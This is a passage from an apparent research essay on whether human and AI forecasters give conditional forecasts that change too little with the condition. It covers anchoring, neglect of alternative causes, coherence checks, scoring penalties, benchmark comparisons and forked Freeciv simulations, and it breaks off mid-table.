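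For the future events, the average probability of "Y, assuming X" was within five percentage points of the average for "X and Y" in eight of the 12 pairs. Since X was usually far from certain, the conditional probability should have been much higher. Some people may have judged how plausible the whole story sounded, without distinguishing between assuming X and predicting it.

The study did not collect estimates of the unconditional probability of Y, so it cannot show whether people started from them. Zhao, Shah and Osherson suggest that people might imagine a few situations in which X holds and judge Y in each, but they note that this does not explain how people make those judgments. One situation they mention is the actual world with X added. A forecaster who imagined that world and changed little else would probably give an estimate close to the unconditional one.

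### Anchoring in language models

Research on language models mostly follows the classic design, in which a high or low number appears in the prompt and the researchers measure how far the answer moves towards it. According to *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Suri and colleagues found such shifts in ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Lou and Sun found that susceptibility differed between GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These are old models, and the evidence on whether stronger ones anchor less is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes the conflicting results:

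- Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in those that reason at length before answering.
- Takenami and colleagues (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in price negotiations.
- Lou and Sun (2026) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

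The tasks differ, so these results do not necessarily contradict each other. Confidence may matter as well as ability. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman finding that models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This resembles the link between uncertainty and compression in people. The finding also suggests that anchoring could be worse on difficult conditional questions than on the factual questions researchers often use to measure it.

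None of these studies seems to have varied a model's unconditional estimate of Y and then asked for the probability of Y with and without X. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) included a prompt meant to counter anchoring, but collected only one probability per question. The anchoring studies therefore make it plausible that a number in the prompt could pull both forecasts in a conditional pair towards it, but they don't show how much of the gap between the two forecasts would remain. They also measure movement towards an anchor, whereas underinference is too little movement in response to evidence, so their results can't be used to set w for a model's conditional forecasts.

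The order of the questions may affect the result. If a model states its unconditional estimate and then forecasts both branches in the same conversation, the estimate is part of the text it responds to, as an anchor supplied by a researcher would be. In a new conversation the estimate is absent, though the model may still arrive at a similar one before it considers the condition.

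## Do forecasters lack a causal model of the question?

An anchored forecaster has some idea of how far to move from the unconditional estimate but stops short. Another forecaster may have no clear idea how the condition X would affect the outcome Y, and so have no basis for two different forecasts. But a poor causal model can distort the gap between them in any direction, so it isn't by itself a reason to expect small gaps.

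### From the condition to the outcome

In the earlier embargo example, the embargo raised the chance of a fuel shortage from 0.2 to 0.8, and a shortage added 0.4 to the chance that the government falls. Multiplying the two changes, 0.6 and 0.4, gives a gap of 0.24.

Now suppose that a neighbouring country would respond to the embargo by sending fuel, so the chance of a shortage rises only to 0.6. The embargo would also raise the chance of a surge of patriotic support from 0.1 to 0.4, and a surge would lower the chance that the government falls by 0.2. If the two effects simply add up, the gap is:

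Through fuel: (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.16

Through patriotism: (0.4 − 0.1) × (−0.2) = −0.06

Total: 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

To get this answer, a forecaster has to think of both routes, estimate how much the embargo changes the probability of each intermediate event and how much that event changes the probability of the outcome, and anticipate the neighbour's response. They also have to allow for other causes, since a fuel shortage adds little if the government is about to fall anyway. The table shows how getting one of these things wrong changes the gap.

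| Mistake | Stated gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Overlooks the patriotic surge | 0.16 |
| Overlooks the neighbour's fuel | 0.18 |
| Thinks a patriotic surge would help to bring the government down | 0.22 |
| Overlooks the fuel shortage | −0.06 |
| Thinks of neither route | 0 |

Most of these mistakes make the gap too large, and one reverses it. The only mistake in the table that removes the gap is failing to think of any route. The gap can also disappear when the forecaster can't tell which way the condition works, as with the AI warning shot. A stated gap of zero is then smaller than the true gap, but not too small given the forecaster's own evidence.

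### Overlooking other causes

One of these steps is allowing for other causes, which psychologists have studied in some detail. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked some people to predict an effect from its cause and others to diagnose a cause from its effect. One version of each question left open whether other causes were present, and another ruled them out. In the first experiment, mental health practitioners judged how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic. The next day they judged it again, assuming that she had no other condition that could make her lethargic.

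When people predict an effect from a cause, ruling out other causes should lower their answer, because the effect has fewer ways to come about. When they diagnose the cause from the effect, it should raise their answer, because fewer other causes could explain the effect. The table gives the average answers of the 265 practitioners, on a scale from 1 to 10, and of two groups of Brown University students, on a scale from 0 to 100.

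| | Practitioners | 75 students, on goals and actions | 63 students, on traits passed from cause to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, other causes possible | 6.9 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| Prediction, other causes ruled out | 6.8 | 58.8 | 75.8 |
| Diagnosis, other causes possible | 5.9 | 54.7 | 69.3 |
| Diagnosis, other causes ruled out | 6.7 | 83.3 | 93.9 |

Diagnostic estimates rose in all three experiments, but predictive estimates hardly changed. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman suggest that people predict by imagining how the given cause would produce the effect, without considering other causes. To diagnose, they have to compare that cause with others.

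An earlier study measured how far this neglect lowers predictions. Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, asked 180 people about 40 cases, such as whether a football team is motivated if its coach is. A team can be motivated for many reasons. For other traits, such as knowing a complicated play, the coach is the only likely source. Different participants estimated the chance that the coach's motivation would itself cause the team's (c) and the chance that the team would be motivated if the coach was not (a). If the causes work independently, these two numbers imply the prediction:

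P(Y | X) = c + a − c × a

Participants' own estimates implied an average prediction of 81%, but their actual predictions averaged 72%, which was not significantly different from c alone. The evidence of neglect is less clear in one comparison. Predictions were about six points higher for traits with many other causes than for traits with few, and participants' estimates implied a difference of about eight points. However, the six-point difference was not statistically significant, and across all 40 cases predictions had almost no correlation with a.

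To check whether people had misread the question as asking only about effects that the named cause produces, Fernbach and Darlow ran a follow-up that mentioned another cause. Predictions rose while estimates of c stayed the same, so people evidently understood the difference between the two questions but hadn't thought of other causes until one was mentioned.

### Too small, too large or backwards

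For a conditional pair, the formula gives a correct gap of c × (1 − a). Forecasters who overlook other causes only when they assume X state a gap of c − a, which is too small, while those who overlook them in both forecasts state a gap of c, which is too large. The table uses an a of 0.32. With that value and a c of 0.72, the formula gives the 81% that people's estimates implied.

| | Strong cause (c = 0.72) | Weak cause (c = 0.10) |
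|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts with and without X | 0.81 and 0.32 | 0.39 and 0.32 |
| Correct gap | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Gap if other causes are overlooked only with X | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Gap if other causes are overlooked in both branches | 0.72 | 0.10 |

The first kind of neglect seems more likely when people consider one branch at a time. When Fernbach and Darlow asked about a world without the cause, people gave higher probabilities if there were many other causes, so they were clearly considering those causes. Someone who answers both branches together might notice that the other causes operate in both, but these experiments did not test that.

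For a strong cause, this neglect shrinks the gap by less than a fifth, so it can't explain forecasters who see almost no difference between the branches. For a weak cause, it can make people lower their forecast when given evidence for the outcome. Brown University (2011) describes experiments in which Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found this reversal. One question was how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. People who first read that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for such cars gave lower answers than people who had not, although others judged the credit to be evidence in favour. The readers may have considered only the credit's effect and forgotten the other reasons people buy these cars.

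*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* offers a rival explanation. It describes a game in which a speaker presents evidence to persuade a listener. Weak evidence moved belief away from the conclusion it supported among the 485 participants (67%) who expected the speaker to choose the strongest evidence available. They could reasonably have concluded that the speaker had nothing better. A forecaster answering a conditional pair has less reason to draw that conclusion, because a question writer isn't usually arguing for an answer. If this explanation is right, the reversal should be rarer in conditional forecasts than in the experiments.

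Poor causal judgment can also create a gap where there should be none. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* reviews studies of causal judgment and reports that people see a stronger causal link when the outcome is common, even if it is equally common with and without the supposed cause.

The kind of causal connection also affects people's estimates. Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012) kept the statistical relationships between three variables the same and changed only the causal story. People thought an event more probable when a chain of causes linked it to the evidence than when both had a common cause. In an observational forecast, the two causal stories should lead to the same probability. A forecaster who looks only for ways X could cause Y may therefore state too small a gap when X is mainly evidence for Y, as a falling barometer is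 for rain.

Since people are better at considering other causes in diagnosis, forecasters could approach the question backwards and ask how likely it is that X will have happened if Y does. Bayes' rule turns the answer into the forecast they need:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

In the running example, X has a probability of 0.10 and Y of 0.24, and X happens in a quarter of the cases in which Y does. This gives 0.25 × 0.24 / 0.10 = 0.60, which is the correct value. When X is rare, though, a small error in its probability can change the result a lot. A forecaster who put X at 0.08 instead of 0.10 would get 0.75.

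### Causal puzzles and causal knowledge

Tests of causal reasoning in language models often use formal puzzles that provide a network of causes and the probabilities, and require a calculation. CLadder, from 2023, is a well-known set of these puzzles, but the scores of models from that time are now mainly of historical interest. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can do the calculation, which is the last step of a conditional forecast, because the puzzle supplies the causal paths and their strengths.

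Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied this kind of calculation in small models they trained themselves. They gave the models pairs of numbers, x and y, in which y was a multiple of x plus random noise, and asked what one y would have been if its x had been different. For example, if y is twice x plus noise, a pair of 3 and 7 implies noise of 1. If x had been 5, with the same noise, y would have been 11. Given enough examples, a model of the same general type as today's language models came close to the best possible accuracy. This shows that such models can learn to change one thing and hold the rest of the situation fixed, but not that a commercial model has learned how strongly a fuel shortage threatens a government.

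Knowledge of real causes is harder to test because only one of the possible conditions occurs. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, how much online loans would have earned at different interest rates. Nobody can observe those earnings, so Yang tested the model on the loans' actual returns instead, and its best predictions explained under 3% of the variation. Yang points out that accuracy on actual outcomes is necessary but not sufficient for good counterfactual forecasts. A model might predict returns from the borrower's income, for example, without being able to predict the effect of changing the rate.

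### Overlooking what people did in response

Newer models can overlook how people respond to a risk as well as what causes it. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In child welfare, for example, the records include some children whom the authorities investigated and helped, and others whom they did not. A child who did well because of that help looks low-risk. Someone deciding whether to investigate needs to know what would happen without help, and under Zhang and Coston's assumptions a programmer can estimate this from the children who received none.

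Without a hint, six older models never made this correction in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models made it in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, models made the correction in 99% to 100% of responses. The newer models nearly always made it when given just a simple description of the intervention and the intended use of the predictions.

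A lack of relevant knowledge does not fully explain these models' responses. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation included the effect of past decisions on the outcomes, but the code did not account for it. Some of these responses may reflect an ambiguous request, because the basic prompt let the model choose what to predict, and a few responses explicitly predicted risk under past practice. Still, like Fernbach and Darlow's participants, the models took another cause into account once somebody mentioned it.

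### Predicting the effects of real policies

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, tested current models on changes that a company actually made. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users submit notes that correct misleading posts. Between November 2023 and October 2025, it announced five changes to this system or its rules, including letting more people write notes and paying 5 to 50 yuan for approved ones. For each change, forecasters predicted whether four measures of activity, such as the number of notes submitted, would increase, decrease or stay stable. They made separate predictions for days 1–14 and days 29–90, for a total of 40 questions.

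Fan and colleagues determined the correct answers by fitting a statistical model to activity before each change and projecting what would have happened without the change. They counted activity more than 20% above this projection as an increase and activity more than 20% below it as a decrease. The forecasters, four language models and 12 people familiar with the system, all received the text of the policy and the earlier activity data.

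| | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | All 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| People, on average | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53% | 25% | 39% |
| Always answering "increase" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Guessing at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

GPT-6-Astra did much better than chance and answered about seven more questions correctly than the average person. But the questions cover only five events, so a good guess about one event's effects can produce several correct answers. Of the 16 increases, 13 followed either the wider eligibility or the payments. Someone who predicted an increase in everything after those two events, and stability after the other three, would score 60%. That forecaster would be distinguishing between conditions, as a conditional forecast requires, but would need only a very simple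 causal model.

The correct answers are also uncertain, because other things may have changed at the same time as the policy. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the outcomes as associated with the policies rather than caused by them. They don't seem to have tested the models without the policy text, which would show how much of the models' accuracy came from that text and how much from the earlier data.

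Predicting the direction of an effect is also easier than predicting its size. In a second task, the models set the assumptions for a simulation of daily activity after each change. The simulated and actual daily figures were almost unrelated, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. The simulation itself may explain some of this failure, but the 67% is still not evidence that GPT-6-Astra could state a gap of the right size.

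### Understanding or memory?

The models' answers may also reflect outcomes described in their training data. All five changes took place before 2026, and Fan and colleagues report no check for this. Detailed daily counts are unlikely to have been widely published, but the training data could have included the fact that the payments attracted more notes.

One way to prevent recall is to disguise the events. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) took five real stories, including the American ruling on TikTok and a crisis over the computer maker Super Micro's stock market listing. They replaced the names, shifted the dates by up to 180 days and had other language models try to identify the original events. Six models then read each story up to a certain date and forecast what came next, at 125 points across the stories. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 75 out of 100, where uninformative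 answers score about 50.

When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the models' scores for probability forecasts rose by only one point on average. This suggests that recognising the events helped little, unless the models could still recognise them in disguise. Wang and colleagues call the disguised stories "counterfactual", but the events unfold as they did in reality, so *SocietyBench* tests forecasting without recall, not how a model responds to a changed condition. A model could do well by continuing each story sensibly, without knowing what would have happened if a court had ruled the other way.

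Randomised experiments offer a more direct test, because the measured effect of a treatment is an interventional true gap. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Fan and colleagues, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues concluded that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. To detect insensitivity, researchers would need to compare the sizes of the predicted and measured effects, not just check that they correlate. Suppose that three treatments raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but every predicted gap is half the size it should be.

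Memory is a more serious problem for published experiments than for Weibo's daily counts, since a model may have read the paper that reports the result. Still, a forecaster who remembers that embargoes have usually weakened governments has good evidence about the next one, and human experts rely on such knowledge too. A forecaster with a causal model could also adjust to changed circumstances. In the embargo example, they would raise the gap from 0.10 to 0.18 on learning that the neighbour could not send fuel, while a forecaster who had only memorised an average effect would have no reason to change it. Researchers can rule out recall by using new experiments with unpublished results, or forked simulations, which run the same artificial world with and without the condition.

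## Can a forecaster be accurate and coherent and still ignore conditions?

New experiments and simulations take a lot of work, so people usually judge forecasters by two easier standards. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls them coherence (whether someone's probabilities obey the laws of probability) and correspondence (whether they agree with what happens). A forecaster can do very well on both while giving the same forecast of Y with and without X.

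### Why coherence checks miss it

Coherence checks compare a forecaster's answers to related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) sets out ten of them. In the running example, the forecaster who ignores X gives X a probability of 0.10 and Y a probability of 0.24. They give the same 0.24 for Y given X and for Y given not-X, and multiply 0.10 by 0.24 to get 0.024 for X and Y together. The table applies four of the checks to these answers.

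| Check | What must be equal | The forecaster's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Y plus not-Y, and 1 | 0.24 + 0.76 = 1 |
| Total probability | The weighted average of the branches, and Y | 0.10 × 0.24 + 0.90 × 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Product rule | X times "Y given X", and "X and Y" | 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024 |
| And/or | X plus Y, and "X or Y" plus "X and Y" | 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.316 + 0.024 |

The forecaster passes all four exactly, although the correct probability of X and Y together is 0.06. The same thing happens with any other numbers. If the forecaster gives X a probability of p and Y a probability of q, their answers imply these probabilities for the four possible combinations:

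- X and Y: p × q
- X and not-Y: p × (1 − q)
- not-X and Y: (1 − p) × q
- not-X and not-Y: (1 − p) × (1 − q)

None of these is negative and they add up to 1, so they form a valid probability distribution. The forecaster's answers all come from this one distribution, so they cannot contradict each other, and a check that looks only at the answers will find no inconsistency. The proof extends to any number of events, as long as every combination of them is logically possible.

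Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's probabilities. They used a language model to select pairs of questions that seemed relevant to each other, but a forecaster who treated every pair as independent would still pass, because a trader could not guarantee any profit.

The exception is a pair of logically connected events. Suppose X is a party winning an election by at least five points, and Y is the same party winning by at least one. X guarantees Y, so P(Y | X) must be 1, and the probability of both must equal P(X). A forecaster who gives 0.24 for the first and 0.024 for the second gets both wrong. Even here, the simplest check, that P(X) must not exceed P(Y), would miss the mistake. Pairs like this can show whether a forecaster reads the condition at all, but not whether they know how an embargo affects a government.

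Checks can also catch a forecaster who ignores X only when a question is phrased as a conditional. Such a forecaster might say 0.24 for Y given X but correctly say 0.06 for X and Y together, which breaks the product rule. However, Paleka and colleagues' formula would give the trader a guaranteed profit of only about 0.0085, below the 0.01 at which they start counting violations. The mistake would slightly raise the forecaster's average incoherence score, but each pair would pass.

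Repeating the unconditional estimate is the easiest way to make a conditional pair coherent, so training forecasters on these coherence checks alone might reward insensitivity. Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent language models also tended to be more accurate, but adjusting a model's forecasts to pass the checks did not improve their accuracy.

### What ignoring the condition costs

Most forecasting tournaments ask for unconditional probabilities. A forecaster who ignores X when estimating the probability of Y given X and one who takes it into account can both answer 0.10 for X and 0.24 for Y, and they get identical scores. If the tournament lets them update, their scores differ only if one of them also ignores the news that X has happened, so a forecaster who responds to news but not to suppositions isn't penalized.

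On conditional pairs there is a penalty, but it is hard to see. In the running example it averages 0.0144 on the Brier score, made up of 0.1296 in the one case in ten where X happens and 0.0016 in the other nine. To estimate how many resolved pairs would reveal it, suppose that:

- every pair has the same probabilities as the running example
- the pairs are independent of each other
- another forecaster states the correct probabilities for the same pairs
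- we want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between their average scores, at the usual 5% level

The difference between the two scores on a single pair has an average of 0.0144 but a standard deviation of 0.122, because luck decides most individual results. The number of pairs needed is:

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.122 / 0.0144)² ≈ 560

X would happen in about 56 of the 560 pairs. At the Conditional Cup's pace of one question a week, collecting that many pairs would take nearly 11 years. The table shows how quickly the number of pairs needed grows as the true gap shrinks, with P(X) still at 0.10.

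| Y given X | Y given not-X | Average penalty for ignoring X | Resolved pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0144 | 560 |
| 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.0036 | 2,100 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.00000036 | 240,000 |

A more direct test is to look only at the pairs where X happened and count how often Y followed. About 15 such cases would usually be enough to tell 0.60 from 0.24, and getting them would take about 150 resolved pairs. But this works only if X raises the probability of Y by a similar amount in every pair. If some conditions made Y less likely, the effects would partly cancel.

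Real questions are not independent either. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the 2024 American presidential election affected the answers to many questions about 2025. If pairs come in groups of ten that depend on the same event, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the number of pairs needed rises from 560 to nearly 1,600. Because many questions share an event, a forecaster who bases every forecast on the assumption that one candidate will win also has a good chance of beating an honest rival who averages over both results. The first forecaster's unconditional forecasts would equal their forecasts conditional on that candidate winning, so a survey that asked only about that condition would make them look insensitive to it.

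### Which forecasts get a score

Metaculus and conditional markets count only the forecasts for the branch that happens. If a coin toss decided whether X happened, the scored forecasts would be a fair sample from both branches. In practice, whether X happens depends on other factors, which affect what we can learn from the scores.

As a result, forecasts for unlikely conditions are rarely scored. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of pairs with a 10% condition and a 90% condition, all with a gap of 0.40. Nine-tenths of the X branches it scores will come from the 90% conditions. In those pairs, the X branch is only 0.04 from the unconditional estimate, so the penalty for ignoring X is only 0.0016. The average penalty across all scored X branches is 0.0144, one-ninth of the penalty for the 10% conditions alone.

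People also choose actions where they expect them to work. Suppose governments have a 0.1 chance of falling without an embargo, and an embargo raises that chance to 0.5 in countries that import their fuel but has no effect in countries that produce it. If only importers are embargoed, the recorded difference between countries with and without an embargo will be 0.40. A forecaster who learned that difference would do well on every embargo that happened. But in a country picked at random from equal numbers of importers and producers, an embargo would raise the chance by 0.20 on average, and in a producer it would not raise it at all. No score would reveal the error, because nobody imposes embargoes on producers.

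### Choosing between actions

Someone deciding whether to do X needs the interventional gap. If Y is worth V and X costs C, then X is worth doing when:

V × [P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not-X))] > C

The unconditional estimate does not appear in this formula. If the interventional gap is 0.40, Y is worth £100 million and X costs £10 million, X brings an expected net gain of £30 million. A forecaster who gives Y the same probability with or without X would calculate a loss of £10 million and advise against X, as they would against any other action that costs money.

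Following this advice also protects the forecaster's record. If X never happens, Y happens 20% of the time, and a forecast of 0.24 incurs a penalty of only 0.0016 per question. That penalty disappears once the forecaster learns the 20% rate from experience. Evidence that the advice is wrong can come only from cases where somebody ignores it.

Epidemiologists face a version of this problem. In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can predict next week's cases accurately with the wrong assumptions about what drives them, so forecasting skill does not guarantee usefulness for policy. To predict the effect of a new measure, the model also needs assumptions about how people will behave and how the measure will change the data. They cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation found that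 nearly 90% did not. A model fitted to what people said might forecast the next survey very well and still be badly wrong about the effect of enforcing a mask rule.

Asking a language model for many conditional forecasts instead of one might help a decision-maker get round this, but not if the model ignores the action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes using an AI system to forecast the outcome for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether the economy is already weak. Comparing combinations that differ only in the action gives something close to a causal forecast, provided the variables include the important common causes of the action and the outcome. If the model gives the same answer whether or not the action happens, all these comparisons give an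 effect of zero.

### How models compare with the best human forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary unconditional questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they trailed by 0.26, which was far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), although four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time.

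The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions come from prediction platforms, and a computer generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to this fixed baseline, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

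A forecaster can score well on the platform questions without knowing much about causes, because ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), calculated that a forecaster who just repeated this price would score about 71 on the benchmark's scale, while superforecasters score about 76 and the best AI system 77. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 entries, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored about 68 with the price and about 52 without it, and always answering 50% would score 50. These models are weaker than the leading systems, which can search for information, so the leading systems may depend less on the price.

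According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's staff tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. The staff thought newer systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but had no up-to-date measurements. They planned to collect some using a strategy game, in which researchers can load a saved game and change one thing.

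### From forecasting to political planning

The best AI systems now predict about as well as the best people. Planners have to predict what will happen, so these results might seem to show that AI systems can plan politically, which means choosing actions that will bring about a result, such as the passage of a law, while other people pursue their own aims.

Accuracy shows part of this ability. An accurate system can find the relevant facts, work out how often similar events have happened and judge what other people are likely to do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A planner with these skills would know the present situation well and often know how it will develop if nobody does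 anything unusual.

But the planner also has to compare actions. Suppose a bill has a 24% chance of passing. Winning over one legislator would raise this to 26%, another to 45% and a third to 25%. A forecaster who says 24% in every case gives the right unconditional probability but can't tell the planner whom to approach. Unconditional questions also don't test whether a system can think of a fourth legislator to approach, or predict how the bill's opponents will respond once they notice the lobbying.

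Small gaps between a model's stated forecasts also don't show that it can't plan. Winning over a single legislator may make no difference if party leaders control the vote. Conditional pairs also usually elicit observational forecasts, which can be equal even when the action has a large effect. A model that understood the warning-shot example perfectly would give the same forecast under both conditions.

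A model may also have knowledge that it doesn't use when asked for a conditional probability, as happens with people. Mellers and colleagues gave 67 superforecasters five problems that supplied all the numbers needed to calculate a conditional probability. Only 34% came within a percentage point of the right answer on the hardest problem, about a ball drawn from one of two urns, and 78% did on the easiest. The superforecasters did better than ordinary forecasters and students, but many still failed at an explicit calculation despite their outstanding records. A model might similarly give the same probability under two different conditions when questioned, yet choose good moves in a negotiation where it can try out replies and see how others react.

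Someone who thinks forecasting accuracy is good evidence of planning ability can also reply that, without some knowledge of causes, it is hard to stay accurate on many subjects as circumstances change. A forecaster who still says 0.24 after X happens will score badly, and in an eventful year important developments affect many questions. For events with no track record, a forecaster may also have to imagine what could happen beforehand and average over the possibilities, which requires forecasts of Y for each one, even if nobody asks to see them.

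How much this reply proves depends on where the accuracy comes from. *Telling the Future* credits AI systems' success largely to base rates and detailed research, which they can produce much faster than people. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own analyses, reports a survey of people whose bots won prizes in a 2025 tournament. In the top 15, 40% said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% in the bottom half of the winners. Base rates and market prices can give accurate forecasts without a causal model, just as a forecaster can predict rain from a barometer without knowing that moving the needle doesn't change the weather. The forecaster's accuracy would suffer only if people began to tamper with barometers, so the reply is most convincing for tournaments with many questions about new policies and unfamiliar situations.

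The model's response to news also matters. If it raises its forecast from 0.24 to about 0.60 after news that X has happened, but still forecasts 0.24 when asked to suppose X, its conditional forecasts don't reflect relevant information it has. If it changes its forecast only after the market price has moved, it may be relying on the traders' knowledge.

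## What have tests of language models found?

Very few studies have asked language models for conditional forecasts where researchers could observe the outcome both with and without the condition. The best example uses a computer game, which lets researchers copy a saved game, change one thing and continue from both versions. Most other studies check only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, and a model can pass that test even if its forecasts never change with the condition.

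### Forecasting in a copied world

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests models' forecasts of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A model receives a report on a game at turn 60, with several maps and about 300 lines of tables and histories. It forecasts events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether one civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

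To test conditional forecasts, Lee and colleagues used forked simulations. They copied the saved game at turn 60, altered the copy and played it on. In one pilot they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury, more than the 455 gold that the richest civilization in their sample report had at that point. The forecasts in both pilots are interventional because the change comes from outside the game.

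Each model forecast the same outcomes with and without the condition, and Lee and colleagues compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered world. The "intervention gain" is how much closer the conditional forecast came. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the average gain was positive for every model in both pilots:

| Condition | Smallest average gain among the nine models | Largest |
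|---|---|---|
| Switch to a republic | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 500 extra gold | 0.013 | 0.062 |

Misreading the report probably didn't distort these results much. When Lee and colleagues asked about facts that were already in the report, all nine models had average Brier scores below 0.032. The gains are therefore some evidence that the models used the condition and that it moved their forecasts in the right direction on average. But the gains measure the accuracy of the conditional forecasts, not the size of the gap.

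### What a positive gain leaves open

A small gain could come from a model that responds fully to a condition of modest importance, or from one that barely responds to a very important condition. Suppose that the gain is a reduction in Brier score, which seems to be what Lee and colleagues mean. Let b be the forecast without the condition, t the correct probability in the altered world, and w the share of the distance from b to t that the model covers. The expected gain is then:

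gain = (t − b)² × w × (2 − w)

This is positive whenever w is between 0 and 2, so a model benefits whether it moves a tenth of the way or almost twice as far as it should. The table shows two ways to produce each reported gain, assuming for simplicity that the correct shift is the same size for every question.

| Average gain | Shift needed, if the model made all of it | Share of the shift made, if 40 points were needed |
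|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 11 points | 4% |
| 0.029 | 17 points | 10% |
| 0.057 | 24 points | 20% |
| 0.062 | 25 points | 22% |

A model in the last column would be severely insensitive, while one in the middle column would not be insensitive at all. Telling them apart requires the ratio of the stated gap to the true gap, which Lee and colleagues do not report. Playing each version of the world once gives only one outcome per branch, which is not enough to estimate a probability. They suggest playing the same world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs. If the outcome has about a 50% chance, measuring the true gap to within ten percentage points would take roughly 200 runs of each version.

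The gains may also have come partly from easy questions. A model can improve its forecast of a treasury 30 turns after a gift of 500 gold by adding 500 to its earlier estimate. Forecasting the number of cities 180 turns after the gift requires some idea of what the civilization will do with the money. An average over all the questions does not show which kind produced the gains.

Another possibility is that the condition made the models less confident. On the benchmark's ordinary questions, the nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could have improved by 0.063 by always answering 50%, which is slightly more than the largest gain from any condition. If the conditional questions were similarly hard, a model that moved its forecasts closer to 50% whenever a question included a condition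 could have had a positive gain without understanding how the condition affected the outcome.

### The placebo control

A placebo condition, which has no bearing on the outcome, can check for this. Lee and colleagues tried one on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine models. Its average Brier score was 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with the placebo and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. The real condition therefore changed the score far more than conditional wording alone did.

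It is surprising at first that the score got so much worse, when the nine models' forecasts had improved. But a gain compares two forecasts with the same outcome, and a score can also change because the outcome is different. Suppose that a civilization's treasury stays below some threshold in the original world and exceeds it in the altered one. A model gives a probability of 0.30 that the treasury will exceed the threshold, and 0.60 if the civilization becomes a republic. Its Brier scores are:

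| | Scored against the original world | Scored against the altered world |
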